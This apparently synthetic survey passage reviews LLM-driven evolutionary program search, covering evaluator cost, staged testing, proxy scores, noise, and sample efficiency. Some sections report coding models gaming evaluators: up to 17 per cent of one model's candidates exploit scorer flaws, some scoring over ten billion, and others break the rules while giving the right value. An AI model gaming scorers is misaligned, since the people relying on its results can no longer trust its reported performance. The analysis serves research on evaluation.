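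The larger difference may be how long each program runs. Gideoni and colleagues stopped each mathematical program after five minutes, and Beck and colleagues after 100 seconds at most, while AlphaEvolve can spend hours testing one candidate. Nobody has yet compared evolution with independent sampling when each test takes hours, which is when reducing the number of samples would help most.

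## What evaluators cost and how they fail

In the runs described so far, writing a candidate cost between a fraction of a cent and about a dollar. The time needed to test one varies far more. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 0.7 milliseconds for checking AlphaEvolve's 48-step method of multiplying matrices, and about four days for testing a fast-charging plan on a real battery, which has to go through 100 cycles. The battery test takes roughly 500 million times as long.

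Many engineering problems fall between these extremes, and researchers usually test candidate solutions in simulators. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) mostly used computer-systems simulators that return a score within minutes. *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (Kon, Jain et al., 2026) simulated a processor clock cycle by clock cycle, and a full test of one design took more than a day.

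| What the evaluator tests | One test | Tests in a week, one after another | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication method | 0.7 milliseconds | about 860 million | Liu and colleagues |
| Kissing number construction in 11 dimensions | 0.62 seconds | about 975,000 | Liu and colleagues |
| Rules for computer systems, mostly simulated | 34 seconds to 3.6 minutes | 2,800 to 17,600 | Cheng and colleagues |
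| Agent scaffold (a program that calls a language model several times) | $1 to $10 | limited by money | Gideoni and colleagues |
| Processor component, short simulation | 2 to 3.6 hours | 46 to 84 | Kon and colleagues |
| Device for trapping light, 3D simulation | about 10 hours | 16 | Liu and colleagues |
| Data-centre network, detailed simulation | 11 to 27 hours | 6 to 15 | Liu and colleagues |
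| Processor component, full simulation | 25 to 28.5 hours | 5 or 6 | Kon and colleagues |
| Charging plan on a physical battery | about 4 days | 1 | Liu and colleagues |

The times for computer systems are the length of each run divided by its number of iterations, so they include the time spent writing programs. Whoever sets the problem usually pays for the tests. For example, AlphaEvolve's customers run the evaluator on their own hardware, which may be a laptop or a supercomputer, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026).

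An evaluator's price and speed determine how many candidates a search can test. Whether testing more of them helps depends on the evaluator's reliability, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates also tends to keep those whose scores are most inflated by error.

### Cheap simulators in systems research

Cheng and colleagues tried language-model search, mainly with OpenEvolve, on 11 problems in networking, databases and the running of AI models. Each run had 70 to 400 iterations, lasted 40 minutes to 12 hours, and cost at most $5 to $20. All 11 problems together took about 1,900 iterations and 42 hours, and cost no more than $132.

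One problem is scheduling jobs on "spot instances", spare machines that cloud companies rent out at 60 to 90 per cent below the normal price but can take back at any time. A program has to decide when to use a spot machine, when to pay full price and when to wait, without missing the job's deadline. The evaluator replayed records of past availability in a simulator built by the developers of the best published policy. In five hours and for less than $20, OpenEvolve produced a policy whose average cost savings were 7 per cent higher than those of the published one.

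The best program appeared at iteration 389 of 400. Early versions tracked how often spot machines had been available, and versions from around iteration 180 adjusted their safety margins to match. Only the best program also rejected machines that were likely to disappear soon. Without a run of independent sampling for comparison, nobody can say how many independent samples would have done as well, though the progression looks like accumulated judgment.

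Results on the other problems varied. A rule for compressing a model's weights was 14.2 per cent worse than the existing method on a standard measure of prediction quality. A program that spreads work across GPUs ran five times as fast as an AI company's unpublished version according to the paper's text, but only twice as fast according to its summary table.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a search can produce more candidates than it needs and still be practical if the simulator is cheap to run. Their figures leave out the time people spent writing the prompts and evaluators, typically a few hours to a few days per problem. They also say it is hard to build a simulator of a complex system that is both cheap and accurate. The $132 therefore covers only the search, after someone has built a good evaluator.

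### Hundreds of samples for a compiler

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) used AlphaEvolve to improve compilers, which turn source code into programs a machine can run. Compilers decide whether to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code, which is called inlining. Good choices make the finished program smaller. AlphaEvolve wrote inlining rules for LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. The evaluator compiled one of Google's internal search applications with each rule and measured the size of the result.

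The search started from a rule that never inlined anything, and after a day and a half it had produced one that did 4.27 per cent better than LLVM's own. The model could use only a fixed list of measurements in that run. When it could use any information in the compiler, it needed more trial and error, but after the same time it had produced a rule that beat a human-written one by 5.23 per cent. The evolved rule had 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for the human-written one.

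Chen and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needed only hundreds of samples to come close to the best known results, so slow evaluation was acceptable "to some extent". If a run processed 300 samples one after another over a day and a half, each could take about seven minutes.

The results were weaker when the goal was speed, where "hundreds of samples" produced rules that roughly matched the existing ones but did not beat them. An inlining rule for Clang, a compiler built on LLVM, began 33 per cent worse than the existing rule and finished 0.2 per cent worse. A rule for deciding which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage went from 0.55 per cent worse to 0.15 per cent worse. The team had chosen size for its pilot because it gives an unambiguous score, while the speed of data-centre programs is hard to model. The size searches may have done better because of that clearer score,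 although there may also have been less speed left to gain.

### Testing in stages

When a full test is expensive, a cheaper test can first remove the weakest candidates. This is called an evaluation cascade. Suppose a full test takes 10 hours and a rough one takes 6 minutes:

1. The model writes 1,000 candidates.
2. The rough test scores all of them, which takes 100 hours.
3. The software keeps the best 50.
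4. The full test scores those 50, which takes 500 hours.

The total is 600 hours, compared with 10,000 for testing every candidate fully. In general, if the rough test costs a, the full test costs b and a fraction f of candidates passes from one to the other, the average cost per candidate is

a + f × b.

The rough test may throw away the best candidate. If a good candidate passes it with probability q, the search needs about 1/q times as many candidates for the same chance of success, so the speedup falls from a factor of about 17 to 17 × q. The cascade still saves time whenever q is above 6 per cent, and picking 50 candidates at random would give a q of 5 per cent. Almost any rough test that beats chance is therefore worth using, as long as generating candidates takes little compute. A rough test that is worse than chance, such as one that favours designs that start well and then stall,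 slows the search.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) applies this idea to the search for new reinforcement learning algorithms, where scoring a candidate requires training an agent. Its tests become more demanding as the pool of candidates shrinks, and only the last few get full training.

Kon and colleagues provide a well-documented cascade. Their system, DuoArchitect, designs prefetchers, which guess what data a processor will need next and load it into fast memory in advance. The best-performing design came from a search of about 13 days:

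| Stage | Time per design | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Quick local test | 1 second to 34 minutes | about 19,800 |
| Short simulation on a cluster | 2 to 3.6 hours | 1,521 |
| Full simulation | 25 to 28.5 hours | 22 |

Full simulations of all 19,800 designs would have taken at least 495,000 hours, or 56 years if run one after another. The simulations the team ran took between 3,600 and 6,100 hours, not counting the quick tests. The team used the 22 full simulations only as a final check and never fed their scores back into the search.

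The winning design made the simulated processor 9.2 per cent faster. On the same benchmark, the human-designed winner of a prefetching championship achieved 3.5 per cent, and an earlier AI-designed prefetcher from ArchAgent v2 achieved 3.9 per cent. To save simulation time, ArchAgent v2 worked on one level of fast memory at a time and mostly on a single processor core. Its slow evaluator therefore limited the kinds of designs it could look for as well as how many it could try. The two systems differ in other ways, so the cascade may not explain the whole improvement.

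How people shorten a test also affects how well it ranks designs. Kon and colleagues checked whether shorter tests ranked eight published championship designs in the same order as full tests. Simulating less of every workload kept 26 of the 28 pairs of designs in order, while simulating fewer workloads kept only 21 and changed the winner.

### Cheap stand-ins for the real score

A proxy evaluator predicts the score that the real evaluator would give. In DuoArchitect, each AI agent edits its design and also builds its own proxy, a fast test called a yardstick. The idea comes from DuoDiscover, the earlier framework that DuoArchitect builds on. For prefetchers, the yardsticks ran 3 to 26 times faster than an evaluation on the cluster. When an agent submits a design, the software reruns the yardstick and records how well its rankings agree with the cluster's.

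Liu and colleagues' system, Janus, also has a language model write the proxies. The model can use background knowledge about batteries or networks to write a plausible formula, and Janus then fits the formula's constants to real test results. The proxies rank new candidates, and the most promising go to the real evaluator. Only candidates with a real score can become parents. Janus also sends an occasional unranked candidate for a real test, in case all the proxies make the same mistake.

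The researchers counted how many real tests Janus and the same kind of search without proxies each needed to achieve 99 per cent of the improvement that the plain search had made by the end of its budget.

| Task | With proxies | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 32 | 82 |
| Network queues | 100 | 222 |
| Optical device | 40 | 48 |
| Chemical reactor | 3 | 15 |
| Stocking perishable goods | 5 | 29 |

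The average reduction was 59.1 per cent, over three runs per task. The last two tasks, where even the plain search needed few tests, raised the average considerably, and the saving for the optical device was only 17 per cent. All five real evaluators were simulators, including the battery one, so Janus has not yet shown the same saving with physical experiments.

A poor proxy can be worse than none. Liu and colleagues also tried a standard statistical model that predicts a program's score from the scores of programs with similar code. On four of the five tasks, the search did worse with this model than without a proxy, probably because programs with similar code can behave very differently.

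Even a good proxy can fail once the search moves away from the examples used to build it. In one experiment, researchers trained a proxy on variants close to the natural form of green fluorescent protein, which glows under certain light, then let a search follow its predictions without updating the proxy. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness of the chosen proteins fell to about 2.9. In such a search, more samples make the result worse.

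### More machines, shorter waits

Parallel testing can shorten the wait for results, and Kon and colleagues used it in two ways. They split each short simulation into about 277 tasks that could run at the same time, so the score came back sooner and could guide the next design. They also tested many designs at once. To finish 1,521 tests of 2 to 3.6 hours each in 13 days, the cluster must have tested an average of 10 to 18 designs at a time.

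If each design had waited for the previous one's cluster score, the search could have tested only 86 to 156 designs in the 13 days. More machines would not have allowed a longer chain of cluster-tested improvements at that speed. Agents could take more steps between those tests by relying on their yardsticks.

### When the best score is the luckiest

Many evaluators give a different score each time they test the same candidate. An agent scaffold, for example, depends on a language model whose answers vary. Suppose 50 candidates are all equally good, and random error with a standard deviation of 3 points affects each score. The highest score will be about 6.7 points too high on average, and the excess grows with the number of candidates:

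| Equally good candidates | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 6.7 points |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points |
| 10,000 | 11.6 points |

These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors. Real candidates also differ in quality, so picking the top scorer helps, but noise reduces the gain. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and the error still has one of 3. Testing 50 candidates once each and picking the top scorer gains about 0.7 points over the average candidate. With nine times as many tests, a search could test 450 candidates once each and gain 0.95 points, or test the original 50 nine times each and gain 1.6. In this example, repeating measurements helps more than adding candidates.

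Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in the automated design of agent scaffolds. A scaffold might ask a language model for a solution, have it criticize that solution and then request a final answer. The task was to design a scaffold that helped GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, answer questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Independent sampling tested 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve tested about 60, and ADAS, a system built for designing scaffolds, ran up to 90 tests. Each search selected a scaffold by its score on the 2024 questions, and the researchers then tested that scaffold on the 2025 questions.

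All three chosen scaffolds lost more than 10 percentage points and did worse on the 2025 questions than a majority vote, which takes the most common of the model's five or ten answers to the same question. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but the majority votes lost only about 5 points.

Noise could account for most of the remaining drop. The searches ran each question only about three times, while Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 runs per question. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so three runs leave a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about 5 points too high by chance. When the researchers ran the chosen scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, the scores were lower than the searches had reported, and ShinkaEvolve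 no longer differed clearly from independent sampling.

Running each question more than 60 times would also cost over 20 times as much. The ADAS search, which tested around 50 scaffolds, cost about $300 and would have cost over $6,000 with that many runs. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend a two-stage cascade that scores every scaffold cheaply, then retests the top 20 per cent with more repetitions. They estimate that this costs half as much as testing every scaffold thoroughly.

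They also recommend choosing the scaffold most likely to beat all the others in a single run, rather than the one with the highest average score. In their example, one scaffold always scores 20 per cent, while another scores 12 per cent nine times out of ten and 100 per cent the rest of the time. The second has the higher average, 20.8 per cent, but loses to the first nine times out of ten.

With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that outperformed every scaffold the original method chose. It performed about as well as a majority vote of ten. Better testing therefore recovered the performance the search had lost to noise, but did not give it a clear advantage over majority voting, which needs no search.

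### Why more samples find more exploits

Retesting reduces random error, but a candidate that exploits a flaw in the evaluator gets the same undeserved score every time. Drawing more samples makes finding such an exploit more likely, just as it does for real solutions. If each independent sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an exploit, a search with 50 samples has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding one, and a search with 10,000 samples has a 63 per cent chance. Even a single exploit wins if it outscores every legitimate candidate.

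Raising the target makes this worse. Let p be the share of candidates that reach the target honestly and e the share that reach it through an exploit. The proportion of apparent successes that are false is then

e / (p + e).

If e, the share of candidates that succeed by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, is 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 100 candidates reach a modest target without the exploit, about 1 per cent of the successes are false. If the target is a record that only one candidate in a million reaches without the exploit, and the exploit still works, 99 per cent of the successes are false. A surprisingly good score from a very large search is therefore a reason to inspect the program before believing the result.

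Some flaws are easy to prevent. Cheng and colleagues give the example of checking that a load balancer schedules every task it receives. The transaction-scheduling evaluator that Oved and colleagues audited lacked a similar check. Someone has to think of each check before the search starts, and the search will try many things that person did not consider.

Kon and colleagues took more elaborate precautions because their agents could edit a private copy of the simulator. The software tests each submission on a clean copy, with no network access. It rejects designs that read hidden parts of the simulated memory, try to open files or start other processes, exceed their storage limits, or copy a published competitor. The agent that directs the search cannot see the scores from the full simulations, and the search never used most of the workloads in those simulations.

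These checks enforce written rules, but a rule's purpose can be unclear. The championship bars prefetchers from directly changing which data the fast memory discards first. The winning design gets a similar effect by requesting data that is already there, which marks that data as recently used and keeps it in the memory longer. Kon and colleagues cite this as one reason the design performs so well. The technique breaks no rule, and the speed gain in the simulator is real. But someone who believed the rule was meant to keep prefetching separate from decisions about what to discard might call it an exploit, and the evaluator cannot determine whether it is one.

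## Whether stronger models need fewer samples

FunSearch wrote about two million programs to reach its best-documented result, and AlphaEvolve typically writes thousands. In 2025 the open-source system ShinkaEvolve reached AlphaEvolve's level on packing 26 circles with about 150. Language models improved greatly over those two years, which makes them the obvious explanation for the drop. But a sample count can fall for three reasons:

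- The model is stronger, so each sample has a better chance of success.
- The search method is better, so the same model gets more useful parents and wastes fewer tries on near-copies.
- The work has moved to a place that the count leaves out, such as longer reasoning before each program, a search that the program itself runs, or parameters that ordinary software tunes afterwards.

A system that needs a hundred times fewer samples is not necessarily a hundred times more efficient. Suppose the original version needs 10,000 samples, each taking 2,000 tokens and one evaluation. A new version needs only 100 samples but reasons for 200,000 tokens over each, so it saves 99 per cent of the evaluations but still uses 20 million tokens. Another version also needs 100 samples but tests 100 variants of each, which saves tokens but no evaluations.

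### ShinkaEvolve's 150 samples

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, credit three changes to the search method. One is the rule for choosing a parent. Each program gets a weight of

σ(λ × (score − median score)) × 1 / (1 + number of offspring),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With the circle-packing setting of λ = 10, a program 0.1 above the median has a first factor of 0.73, and a program at the median has 0.5. If the better program already has three offspring, its weight drops to 0.18, and an unused median program becomes almost three times as likely to be the parent.

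ShinkaEvolve also rejects near-copies before testing them. It turns each new program into a list of numbers representing its content and compares it with those of earlier programs. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. This saves evaluations, but generating the rejected program has already used a model call.

The last change is to how the software chooses which model writes the next program. It calls a model more often if that model's programs have improved on their parents, and it gives extra credit for large improvements. The circle-packing run used five models, from GPT-4.1 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.

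In ablations on circle packing, always editing the starting program did worst. Always editing the best program worked well at first and then stalled, while results under the weighted rule kept improving. Rejecting near-copies helped a lot, and adding a language model's assessment helped little. The benefit of choosing among models is less clear. Lange and colleagues call it significant in one place and slight in another. Their single-model baseline was the small GPT-5 nano, so some of the gain may come from having stronger models in the mixture.

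These experiments suggest that the method matters, but Gupta and colleagues, in a much larger study, found no elaborate method that reliably beat editing the best program. The count of 150 also leaves out the search done by the winning program itself, which lays the circles out in a spiral and then alternates between a standard optimizer and random moves. The prompt contained expert hints, and the checker tolerated errors of up to one millionth. With an exact checker, ShinkaEvolve needed more samples to reach nearly the same score.

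Gideoni and colleagues estimate that the run cost about $12, or 8 cents per sample. That is more than a hundred times FunSearch's estimated price per program.

A small sample count does make slow tests practical. Lange and colleagues also used ShinkaEvolve to improve a formula that spreads work evenly among the parts of a language model. Each test meant training a model with 556 million parameters on two billion tokens, so they stopped after 30 iterations. The new formula kept a small advantage over the standard one in a model five times as large.

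### Thousands of versions of one program

*X-evolve* reduces the number of model calls by having each call produce many candidate programs. The model writes a program, marks the places where another choice might work, and lists the alternatives. A program with three such places and three options at each stands for 27 programs. The program that produced the system's cap set record had 31 places with three options each, or about 600 trillion versions.

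Ordinary software then searches among the versions:

1. It builds a batch of versions by picking an option at random for each place.
2. The evaluator scores the batch, and each option keeps the highest score of any version that contained it.
3. The next batch favours the options with high scores.
4. When several batches in a row bring no improvement, the software discards the options that the best versions did not use. It stores what remains for later prompts.

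The developers typically needed fewer than 20,000 calls, which would cost about $18 at the prices they quote. FunSearch made a million or more, so they claim a saving of up to a hundredfold. The comparison is rough because they could not run FunSearch themselves. They also started with knowledge that FunSearch had to discover, including the symmetry of good admissible sets.

On the eight-dimensional cap set problem, *X-evolve* found a set of 512 in three of five runs, while FunSearch found one in four of 140. Restarts may explain part of the difference. X-evolve ran four searches in parallel and restarted the worse half after every 3,200 calls. Without restarts, none of five runs succeeded, although a difference that large would occur by chance one time in twelve.

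Another ablation compared the system with a version that wrote ordinary programs. The task, from the theory of error-free communication, was to find as many messages as possible that noise cannot confuse with one another. Each message has five symbols, drawn from 13 arranged in a circle, and noise can turn a symbol into its neighbour. The system found sets of more than 9,126 messages within 11 calls, whereas the version that wrote ordinary programs needed more than 2,854 calls.

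But the two versions needed similar numbers of evaluations to reach similar scores. The best average results took about 260,000 evaluations with batches of 8 versions and 1.4 million with batches of 64. Most of the saving therefore came from moving work from the model to the evaluator. This is worthwhile when an evaluation takes milliseconds, but if each one took an hour, 260,000 would take about 30 years on one machine.

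### Several programs in one answer

*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) modified OpenEvolve to ask for up to seven different programs in one call. Evolutionary prompts are long, so sending one prompt for seven programs is much cheaper than sending seven. Each island asks for two more programs per call after three rounds in a row add nothing to the stored programs, and two fewer after three in a row each add something.

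OpenEvolve and TurboEvolve each evaluated 800 programs on five mathematical tasks and 100 on three GPU code optimisation tasks. TurboEvolve made 73 per cent fewer model calls on average, cost 71 per cent less and finished with a better score in 13 of 16 comparisons. Both systems evaluated the same number of samples, so the reduction in calls was not a gain in sample efficiency.

Joint calls, in which the model writes seven programs together, did bring some real gain, however. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, they averaged 0.331 after nearly 800 programs, while separate calls with the same parents and prompts averaged 0.347 after as many. In a joint call, the model can make each program different from the others, which it cannot do across separate calls. On circle packing, the first program in an answer improved on its parent 9 per cent of the time, and at least one of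 the seven did so 33 per cent of the time.

Adjusting the number of programs per call helped too. Yang and colleagues found that the adaptive version reached a total radius of 2.635 after about 212 programs on average, compared with 369 when the number was fixed at three and more than 550 when it was fixed at five or seven. The model was the same throughout, so the reduction came from the search method.

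### Longer work on each program

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, coding agents beat OpenEvolve on circle packing with the same budget of 40 million tokens and less than a third as many candidates. But the tokens cost $391 for the agents and $245 for OpenEvolve, even with the same model.

The researchers therefore also ran OpenEvolve with a cheaper model and a budget of $392. It wrote 4,239 programs and stalled at 2.502, so the extra samples did not make up for less work on each. But this baseline looks weak, because in Yang and colleagues' experiments OpenEvolve reached 2.631 with Gemini 2.5 Flash after 800 programs, for about $23. Differences in prompts and settings probably account for much of the gap.

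Part of the agents' advantage came from testing candidates before submitting them. Giving the agents a database of all earlier attempts brought no clear benefit, and reading it used tokens that they could have used to write new programs.

### Training the model during the search

The systems described so far keep the model's parameters fixed. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train the model on the very problem it is trying to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, repeats four steps:

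1. The software picks eight earlier solutions, favouring those that score well or that it has seldom used.
2. The model writes 64 programs from each, or 512 in all.
3. The evaluator scores them.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write programs like the best ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average score. A discovery needs only one excellent program, so TTT-Discover weights each program by e^(βR), where R is its score and a larger β gives the best programs a larger share of the weight. If β is 10, a program that scores 1.0 gets about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.7.

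A run of 50 rounds takes 25,600 samples and costs about $500, or about 2 cents per sample. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the method lowered the best known value for Erdős' minimum-overlap problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced a GPU program that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. New programs for the GPU task scored higher as training went on and passed the human record.

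Training the model during the search raises p, the chance that one sample succeeds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues still used 25,600 samples, several times AlphaEvolve's typical number. With that many samples and some training, they got record results from an open model, whereas earlier systems had relied on stronger, closed ones.

Written notes may do the same job as training with fewer resources. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, removed the training from TTT-Discover and a similar system and had the model keep two sets of notes instead. One lists common causes of failure and how to avoid them, and the other describes ideas that have raised a score. Later prompts include the notes that seem relevant.

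This beat the published results of training on all five mathematical tasks, with 83 to 85 per cent less computation and about half the running time. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.380927 against 0.380932 on the minimum-overlap problem with the smaller model, and the researchers took the training scores from the earlier papers instead of repeating those runs. Even so, the result suggests that a model can keep in its prompt much of what it learns during a search.

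*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a compromise that trains only a small model, which suggests high-level changes, and uses a larger model with fixed parameters to write the programs.

### Changing only the model

Few studies keep the method fixed and change only the model. The most direct test of a newer model, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026), did not use evolutionary search. It gave nine models 113 mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check, including 103 unsolved problems. Each model had one attempt per problem, except for an extra query on the few that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved.

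| Study | What stayed fixed | Weaker and stronger model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X-evolve* | The search method | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | 796 and 1,488 calls to match a record |
| Yang and colleagues | OpenEvolve or TurboEvolve, and the number of programs | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | Newer model ahead in 9 of 16 comparisons |
| Georgiev and colleagues | AlphaEvolve | A cheap model, a strong one | About twice as many calls with the cheap model |
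| Liu, Chen and colleagues | TTT-Discover with training, with notes or with neither | Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-120b | Larger model ahead in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* | The coding-agent software | GPT-5.1 Codex mini, GPT-5.2 Codex | Up to 110 and roughly 33 to 44 candidates to reach AlphaEvolve's level |
| Wang and colleagues | One attempt per problem | GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 8 and 13 problems solved |

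The *X-evolve* test covered six models, with three runs each, on the communication problem, where the best known set has 9,633 messages. The smallest model needed the fewest calls on average, but individual runs varied from 147 to 4,199 calls, too widely to rank the models by their averages. One model with eight billion parameters never matched the record, which the developers say is because it often ignored the required format. They conclude that a model has to follow instructions and read the example programs well, and that further capability adds little.

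FunSearch's developers thought much the same about their choice of model. But FunSearch and X-evolve both ask the model for a short function of a known kind, and X-evolve then tries many versions of it. This gives a stronger model little opportunity to show its advantage.

The comparison between the two Gemini models is equally weak evidence. Given the same number of programs, the newer model did better on four of eight tasks with OpenEvolve and five of eight with TurboEvolve, about what chance would produce.

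The larger model, which has 15 times as many parameters, has a more consistent advantage in Liu, Chen and colleagues' results. It lost only once, on an autocorrelation inequality, when tested with neither training nor notes. But the method mattered about as much as the model. The small model with notes beat the large model without them on two of three problems.

The table's figures for the coding agents are estimates. GPT-5.2 Codex reached AlphaEvolve's level after about 3.9 million tokens, or 33 to 44 candidates at its average rate. GPT-5.1 Codex mini reached that level within 110 candidates and 40 million tokens in its better run. Each condition had only two runs, so luck could explain much of the difference.

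Wang and colleagues provide the clearest case of a stronger model succeeding more often per try. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three open problems and five of the ten problems with known answers. GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved the same three open problems and three more, along with seven of the ten with known answers. Its answers were slightly shorter on average, at 37,100 output tokens compared with 40,600, so longer answers do not explain the improvement. The tokens used per solved problem fell from 573,000 to 322,000. These counts would not include any extra attempts that a company's software makes to produce a single answer.

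The model tried each of the 103 open problems once, so there was no repeated sampling on any one problem, but it still had 103 chances to succeed. Its six successes show that it could solve some of the easier problems on the first attempt. They are weak evidence of how many samples it would need to solve a particular problem of interest.

These comparisons suggest that a stronger model needs fewer samples when it can use its abilities, for example by reasoning at length or testing its own code. When it only supplies small variations for a search to sort through, it needs only slightly fewer samples, or no fewer. In X-evolve, the stronger model needed no fewer tries to reach a target, while with AlphaEvolve and the coding agents it needed about half or a third as many. A reduction of that size cannot account for a drop from two million programs to 150.

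Stronger models can also waste samples by exploiting flaws in the scorer. In the coding-agent experiments, 8 to 17 per cent of GPT-5.2 Codex's candidates did this, while none of the mini model's did. Without a second agent to reject them, some of these candidates scored more than ten billion on a task whose true record is about 2.636. Wang and colleagues found no simple increase in rule-breaking with model strength. GPT-5.4 Pro gave 43 answers that had the right value but broke the rules, for example by computing a number where the problem asked for a formula, and GPT-5.6 Sol Max gave 16.

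### Proofs by reasoning models and agent teams

During 2026, reasoning models began to settle well-known open problems without a human-designed search like FunSearch's. Wang and colleagues list several results from that summer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, and an internal OpenAI model called Astra produced ten results, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. An unreleased Claude model proved that more than two thirds of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function are simple and lie on the critical line. The list doesn't include how many attempts or how much computing each result took.

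Teams of agents make the effort even harder to judge. On 31 August 2026, Google (2026) announced that teams of agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The proofs of one, Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, run to more than 40 pages and were verified by the proof checker Lean. The agents criticize and revise one another's work for hours or days. The announcement does not give the number of agents, the cost, or how many other problems the teams tried and failed to solve.

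How to read the result depends on those numbers. If 50 agents each tried one idea an hour for three days, they would make 3,600 attempts, about as many as a typical AlphaEvolve run, while a single agent pursuing one line of argument for three days would make one. Lean would accept the proof in either case. Its check also makes it safer to generate many attempts, because a wrong proof wastes only the time needed to reject it.

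In Tsoukalas and colleagues' experiments on formal proof search, a very simple method rivalled AlphaEvolve. They report that the experiments cost hundreds of dollars each, but the cost alone does not show how much of the success came from the model and how much from the number of proofs it tried.

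## How automated scientists choose their experiments

In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small open-source program that lets a coding agent run machine-learning experiments unattended. It is a convenient case for studying choice, because each idea leads to one experiment and each experiment has a clear result. The agent starts with a script that trains a small language model. VentureBeat describes the loop:

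1. The agent reads the script and picks a change, such as a different learning rate or a deeper network.
2. It edits the script and trains the model, typically for five minutes on one GPU.
3. The script measures the validation loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it did not train on.
4. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

The website Garry's List points out that giving every experiment the same five minutes allows a fair comparison between very different changes, such as a new architecture and a new batch size. The time limit also allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. A chart of one run shows 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements (18 per cent). Fortune (2026) reports that a longer run of 700 experiments over two days produced 20 improvements (3 per cent).

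At five minutes per experiment, an improvement took about 28 minutes of GPU time in the shorter run and almost three hours in the longer one. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes from the longer run to a larger model, and they made its training 11 per cent faster, so the improvements on the small model could not all have been lucky scores.

### What the share of kept changes measures

The share of experiments that yield a kept improvement is a rough measure of how well a system chooses, though it has several flaws. The share would be 100% for an agent that always predicted correctly which changes would work, and close to zero for one that edited at random.

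Easy gains come first. A new training script usually has some badly chosen settings, and fixing them takes little insight. Once they are fixed, an agent with the same judgment will succeed less often. The drop from 18 to 3 per cent may reflect this, although the two runs may also have differed in other ways.

Small changes succeed more often than large ones. Suppose a small adjustment to the learning rate works one time in five and lowers the loss by 0.1 per cent, while a new architecture works one time in fifty and lowers it by 3 per cent. The average reduction per experiment is 0.02 per cent for the adjustments and 0.06 per cent for the architectures. An agent that tried only new architectures would make three times as much progress as one that tried only adjustments, despite succeeding a tenth as often.

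Luck adds some successes of its own. Suppose no change had any effect and the scores differed only by random variation. Experiment number k would still have the best of k + 1 scores, counting the starting one, with probability 1/(k + 1). After N experiments, the loop would have kept on average

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

useless changes. That is about 4 for 83 experiments and 6 for 700. Karpathy's agent did better than this in both runs, but a few of its kept changes could be accidents.

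The most serious flaw is that the share of changes kept has no baseline. Keeping 18 per cent is impressive if random edits to the same script succeed 1 per cent of the time, but poor if they succeed 20 per cent of the time. Comparing a system with independent sampling at a known budget is a better measure of its judgment, and Google has published such a comparison for a system that writes scientific software.

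### Picking a branch to extend

Autoresearch always works from its best version so far. The first version of Sakana AI's The AI Scientist was even more constrained. Each change built on the experiment just before it, inside a code template that people had written for the topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) says that this often led to short-sighted experiments.

The AI Scientist-v2 needs no code template and keeps a tree of experiments, so it can return to an earlier one and try a different follow-up. At each step it selects several experiments to follow up in parallel. With a fixed probability it picks one that crashed and tries to repair it. Otherwise a language model picks a working experiment based on the scores, how the training went and the quality of the plots.

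The tree grows in four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main research and ablations. After each stage, a language model picks the best experiment as the starting point for the next stage. The system also repeats that experiment with different random seeds, which helps show whether the result was luck.

Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, roughly in the top 45 per cent of submissions, and the workshop would have accepted it if people had written it. Three submissions are too few to estimate the system's success rate. Another limit of counting kept improvements is that it leaves out negative results. The successful paper reported that a training technique did not work, and Autoresearch would have discarded all of its experiments.

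Google's ERA, short for Empirical Research Assistance, uses a formula to choose where to continue. It writes scientific programs for tasks that have a numerical score, such as forecasting hospital admissions. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, give each program a priority of

rank score + c × (1/n) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this program),

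where n is the number of programs in the tree and c is a constant, which they set to 1. The rank score is higher for better programs. A program's visits are one for itself and one for each of its descendants. The program with the highest priority becomes the parent of the next one.

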